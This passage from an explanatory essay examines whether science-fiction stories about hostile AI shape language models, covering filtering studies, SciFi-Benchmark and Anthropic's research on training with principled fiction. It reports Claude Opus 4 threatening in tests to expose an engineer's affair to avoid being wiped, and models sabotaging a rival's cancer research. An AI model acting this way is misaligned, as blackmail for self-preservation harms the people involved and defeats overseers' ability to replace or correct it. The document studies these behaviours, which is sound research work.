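None of this evidence isolates the effect of stories about conquest. The filter removed technical articles as well as stories about villainous AIs, and the invented documents included research papers and news reports as well as science fiction. Tice and colleagues did test fiction by itself, but only by adding a kind and loyal AI to old novels, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. This worked much less well than the plainer documents, possibly because most of a novel is about scenery and other characters.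 If so, a page of *Colossus* may teach a model less about hostile machines than a page of an essay predicting them.

Tice and colleagues also lacked the resources to train each version of the model several times, so they could not measure how much the results varied by chance. Their questions offered only two answers, and a model that picks the right one may still act differently when it has real tools and a long task.

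### Blackmail and better stories

Anthropic has blamed stories for the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, a model that millions of people used. In tests before its release in 2025, it sometimes threatened engineers who were about to replace it. In one version of the test, the model works for an invented organisation and reads emails showing that a man called Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the plan. Like Colossus, these models give an ultimatum that threatens something the victim cannot bear to lose. But they have power over only one man, and carrying out the threat would not save them if he refused.

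The company said in May 2026 that it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test it had to act by itself with software tools. It therefore seems to have treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining. One clue is that the model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, so its good habits may have been tied to the Claude character.

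Kutasov and colleagues tried to change those expectations by training models on new stories in which AIs followed the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In a related test, training on the stories reduced the rate at which a model sabotaged a rival's cancer research from over 65 per cent to around 45 per cent, according to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the principles reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

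These results are good evidence that fiction can improve a model, but weaker evidence that fiction caused the misbehaviour, because Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether a model trained without the old stories would still resort to blackmail. They say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The best remedy they found was to train a model on conversations in which it gave people careful advice about their own moral dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests fell to about 1 per cent, with far less text than training on improving fiction had needed. So even if the old stories caused the problem, a company could fix much of it without removing them from the training data.

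The tests also involve a machine trying to survive rather than rule. A model trained on text about Colossus might have learned to make threats, or that machines get their way by making threats, or only that such stories end unhappily for people. Nobody can tell from the blackmail rate which of these it learned, if any.

### Asking a model what Skynet should have done

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used the stories to test AI models in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model list 824 works, mostly science fiction but including 95 science books, and recall the moments when an AI or robot made an important decision. The model turned each moment into a question with several possible answers. For a small part of the collection, 51 questions with 264 answers, people voted on which actions they would want a machine to take.

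The fictional machines' decisions matched the human votes 21.2 per cent of the time. A current model's decisions matched them 79.4 per cent of the time, or 95.8 per cent when the model also had a written list of rules. Sermanet and colleagues derived these rules, which they called a constitution, from the same kind of stories. When the model received instructions meant to make it behave badly, its agreement with the human votes fell to 23.3 per cent without the rules but only to 92.3 per cent with them.

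One question puts the model in Skynet's position, about to launch a nuclear attack. The voters preferred every alternative to Skynet's decision to launch, including holding fire, explaining its worries to humanity and proposing to work on them together. The model with the rules agreed. A model's ability to recognise the better choice is encouraging, but the fictional machines are a low standard because writers have them make bad decisions to create a plot. Choosing from a list is also much easier than acting well under pressure. The models in Payne's war games could have made concessions but never did.

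The questions are also less faithful to the stories than they look, because a model generated them from memory, not from the scripts. In the Skynet question, the machine wants to preserve life on the planet, whereas in *The Terminator* it is afraid of people. Sermanet and colleagues noticed this mistake but did not think it mattered for their purpose of finding hard decisions, though it would matter to anyone who used the results to study the film.

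Some of the rules carried over assumptions from the stories they were based on. One that the model derived from *R.U.R.* reads, "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Sermanet and colleagues give it as an example of how science fiction biases the rules towards conflict. The rule would forbid the massacre in Čapek's play, but Skynet could have used the self-defence exception to justify its launch.
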